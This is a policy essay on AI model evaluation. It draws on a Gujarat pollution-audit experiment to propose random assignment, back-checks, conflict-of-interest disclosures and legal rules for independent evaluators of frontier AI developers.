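About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very high readings from plants in the old system, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped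 the highest 1% of readings.

Duflo and colleagues changed all parts of the reform at once, so they could not measure the effect of each. They found that reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which supports using such pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who faces back-checks but still has to win clients can profit from a reputation for leniency. An auditor assigned by the regulator may still skip the measurements if the fee is too low.

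The central pool in the Gujarat experiment came from money raised for the study rather than from the plants, so the experiment did not fully test a levy. Companies that have to finance a pool may try to influence the people who run it, and the experiment does not show how well those people would resist.

### What AI could copy

Random assignment needs several evaluators who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the experiment's first year. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, estimates that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI. Few of them could examine a model's training, and fewer could assess whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. Choosing at random among all of them would often pick one that could not do the work.

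A lottery among two or three qualified evaluators would still help, as long as the developer could not veto the result. If only one evaluator is qualified, a third party could set its fee and guarantee it several years of work. The evaluator would then risk less by writing a critical report, although the developer could still make the work harder by withholding information.

Back-checks are easier to copy. A second evaluator could score a random 20% of the first evaluator's transcripts again, without seeing the original scores. If the first evaluator had shaded ten judgements, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is:

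1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The calculation assumes each judgement has an independent one-in-five chance of selection. A generous judgement in the sample could also go unnoticed, since the second evaluator might make the same choice. But checking a sample costs much less than repeating a whole evaluation, and it needs little new access if the original evaluator has kept full logs.

Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that did not compete for the same audits, so they had no market to protect. In AI, government testers or university researchers could do these checks. Another specialist evaluator might be less suitable, because the field is small and people move between organisations. In the November essay, Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. A check by either organisation on the other would still be useful, but readers should know about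 the connection.

Paying evaluators for accuracy suits only some AI evaluations. Two evaluators can look at the same transcript and decide whether an agent used a forbidden tool, so a back-check is a reasonable standard. No similar measurement exists for a judgement that a model's catastrophic risk is low. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second opinion on such a judgement, they might learn to predict that opinion instead of giving their own.

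Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could punish the plants. The pollution board's records for 2008 to 2011 included 4,269 actions against plants in the study, from warning letters to orders cutting off their electricity. An AI developer that receives an accurate but critical evaluation may face no penalty. Better incentives for evaluators could therefore improve the records without making the models much safer.

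### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have also tried to set their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), so some of the people who helped write the rules also work under them.

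Section 2.2 sets the condition that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. A checklist at the end restates the conditions as questions that an evaluator can answer in a published report. Adoption is voluntary, and early users included METR, SecureBio and Transluce.

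SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra shows how the checklist helps a reader. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before the model's release, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but then received only four days. SecureBio disclosed this next to AEF-1's guidance that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. A reader who sees that the tests found little can consider whether the evaluator ran out of time.

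SecureBio could report that it had too little time, but AEF-1 is voluntary and gave it no power to obtain more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies "have all the bargaining power" and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

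### Bak-Coleman's objections

After the November essay, people involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard as a reply to the charge that the Forum's members were too close to the industry. It did not persuade him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard's 19 pages leave gaps that older fields closed long ago.

The clearest gap is in the checklist's question about employment, which covers only whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

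One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was no. METR disclosed the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. A former OpenAI employee also worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

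His objection about competitors is also sound. Section 2.2 covers only control by the company under evaluation, so it would not stop a rival from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake may have no effect, but a report that damaged OpenAI could help one of Goodfire's investors.

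AI evaluation could adopt a stricter rule from medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an evaluator with such a tie could help design a test and leave the final judgement to colleagues.

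The objection about families is partly right. AEF-1 does appear to treat shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant as relevant. But in Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator gives his shares to his sister, takes money from his father's charity and receives a job offer from the company during the evaluation. No specific question on the checklist covers any of this. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose relevant conflicts covers all of it, so an evaluator who stayed silent would still break the standard. In practice, though, people tend to disclose what they are specifically asked about.

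Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address evaluators' hope of future access. No disclosure form could, because the developer decides whom to invite back. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A contract guaranteeing access for several years, whatever the evaluator found, would do more to address the problem than further disclosure.

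His remaining objection is that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty might cover stakes the evaluator knows about, but an evaluator may not know what its donors own. One remedy would be to name every donor who supplies more than a tenth of an evaluator's income and list that donor's known holdings in frontier developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI risk. A list of large donors would help readers assess that criticism too.

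The objections show that AEF-1 needs more specific questions, most of which would be easy to add. They don't show that a tie changed any finding, and Bak-Coleman chose the examples to make his case. The need for expertise also limits how strict the rules can be. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers have probably crossed with those of people at the companies. Excluding everyone who had worked at a developer in the past four years might leave too few people for some tests. Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have published a reply to the December essay.

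### Conditions for embedded evaluators

The public letter of 18 September 2026 that called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators came from the same Forum. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1 on competitors. It would bar any frontier developer, not just the one under evaluation, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. It would also rule out any payment that depends on the findings.

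Each developer would admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another or with the company's staff, making it harder for the developer to rely on one friendly opinion. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who assess risk, and could speak directly to the board. The developer could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as protecting security or customers' data. The signatories also want protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can trust to continue after an unflattering report.

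OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research meets some of these conditions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but it can't ask them to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

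The rule about interviews is weaker. Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which is better than silence. But the rule still gives OpenAI some power over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

Employees may also be afraid to speak to evaluators. According to CNBC, OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from employees who fear dismissal, and the letter's protections against retaliation cover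 evaluators but not the staff they interview.

The signatories are well qualified, but some have an interest in the outcome. Several run evaluation organisations that would gain work if developers accepted the letter, and its ban on other significant business would exclude large consultancies that might compete with them. That interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, since the ban follows from the conflict that Accenture's sales partnership creates. The letter also has no legal force.

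### What the law requires

Governments have moved faster to recognise evaluators than to decide who should pay them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 813, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of evaluators.

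Evaluators still sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, and Bauer-Kahan has said that this can create a conflict of interest. Under SB 813, independence will depend heavily on how strict the standards are. AB 1405 should make it easier to see who is doing this work, but registration is not evidence that an evaluator is independent of the companies it assesses. The registry could still help a shared record network if each evaluation record included the evaluator's registration number. Readers could then find all of that evaluator's work and see how often it had assessed the same client.

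Newsom left it to a group of experts, due to report in November, to recommend whether the most advanced developers should have to admit embedded evaluators and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit. The definition matters because a mandate can fail if its scope is too narrow. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but apparently covered too little to change employers' behaviour much.

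Financial auditing offers a stronger model than a register. Since 2002, a private non-profit corporation has overseen the auditors of US public companies. It decides which auditors can do the work, investigates them and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but legislators did not adopt the idea. Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports, which suggests that rotation alone would not have been enough.

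At the federal level, the companies' commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company can hire its own auditor, and CNBC noted that nobody had settled how to fund the auditors, what access they would get or how they would report.

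A consultancy that also sells the developer's products could therefore probably count as "independent" under the accord, though it would fail the test in the Forum's letter. OpenAI says that its November agreements with four evaluators fulfil its commitments under the accord. Thezvi finds this plausible, but points out that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, 17 days before OpenAI signed the accord at the White House, Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee.

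Other countries have not gone much further. Nearly 30 support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation of large developers but does not require it, NPR reports. NPR also found no law in force that required third-party evaluation when the companies signed the accord.

### The disclosure attached to a record

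A record network can refuse any evaluation record that lacks a statement of the evaluator's interests, without waiting for legislators to act. The statement should be part of the record so that it stays with the score. The table lists suggested contents for the statement, based on AEF-1, the gaps that Bak-Coleman found and the cases above.

| Field | What the evaluator should state | Why it matters |
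|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who chose the evaluator, and whether the developer commissioned other reports that nobody has published | A developer with three reports can publish only the mildest |
| Payment | Who paid, how they set the fee, any free computing, and any other business with the developer | Accenture both evaluates and sells Anthropic's products |
| Owners and donors | Anyone with a stake in the evaluator or a large share in its funding, with their known holdings in frontier developers | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI |
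| Jobs | Work for any frontier developer in the past four years, and any job talks under way | A METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic |
| Personal ties | Close relationships with a developer's staff, and relatives' shares | A sibling's shares may matter as much as a spouse's |
| Time and access | What the evaluator asked for and what it received | SecureBio had four business days to test Astra |
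| Publication | Who could remove material, what kind they removed, and whether it affected the conclusions | Readers cannot otherwise tell whether the worst finding is missing |
| Safeguards | Who stood aside from which decisions, and the results of any back-check | A tie matters less if somebody independent repeated the work |

Some of these entries can be short. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states in one sentence that, except where the report notes otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Personal ties need more care, because the public doesn't need to know the names of the people in a relationship. The public record could describe the kind of tie and the person's role in the evaluation, while the record holder keeps the names in a restricted file.

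Like the harm field in an incident record, the form should separate "none" from "not checked". An evaluator that has never asked its donors about their investments cannot truthfully write "none". The evaluator should also update the statement if something changes soon after publication, such as a staff member joining the developer.

Disclosure lets readers treat a report with more caution, but it doesn't make the report less biased. In Gujarat, for example, everyone involved already knew that plants chose and paid their auditors. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. The auditors still filed false readings, and the regulator responded by giving the reports little more than a formal review.

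Knowing about the conflict did not help the regulator correct the figures either. Under the old system, auditors reported about 83% of readings as within the limits, but 29% of all readings were falsely reported this way. Roughly a third of the favourable readings were therefore wrong, and nobody could tell from the reports which ones. Distrusting all of them would have been unfair to the honest plants. The back-checks solved this problem by supplying a second measurement.

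An honest evaluator may fail to disclose a bias because they haven't noticed it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others which suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator in that position can complete every field truthfully and still give the developer the benefit of the doubt in each close case. A network should therefore use the disclosures to prioritise back-checks, starting with favourable reports from evaluators with large financial ties to the developer.
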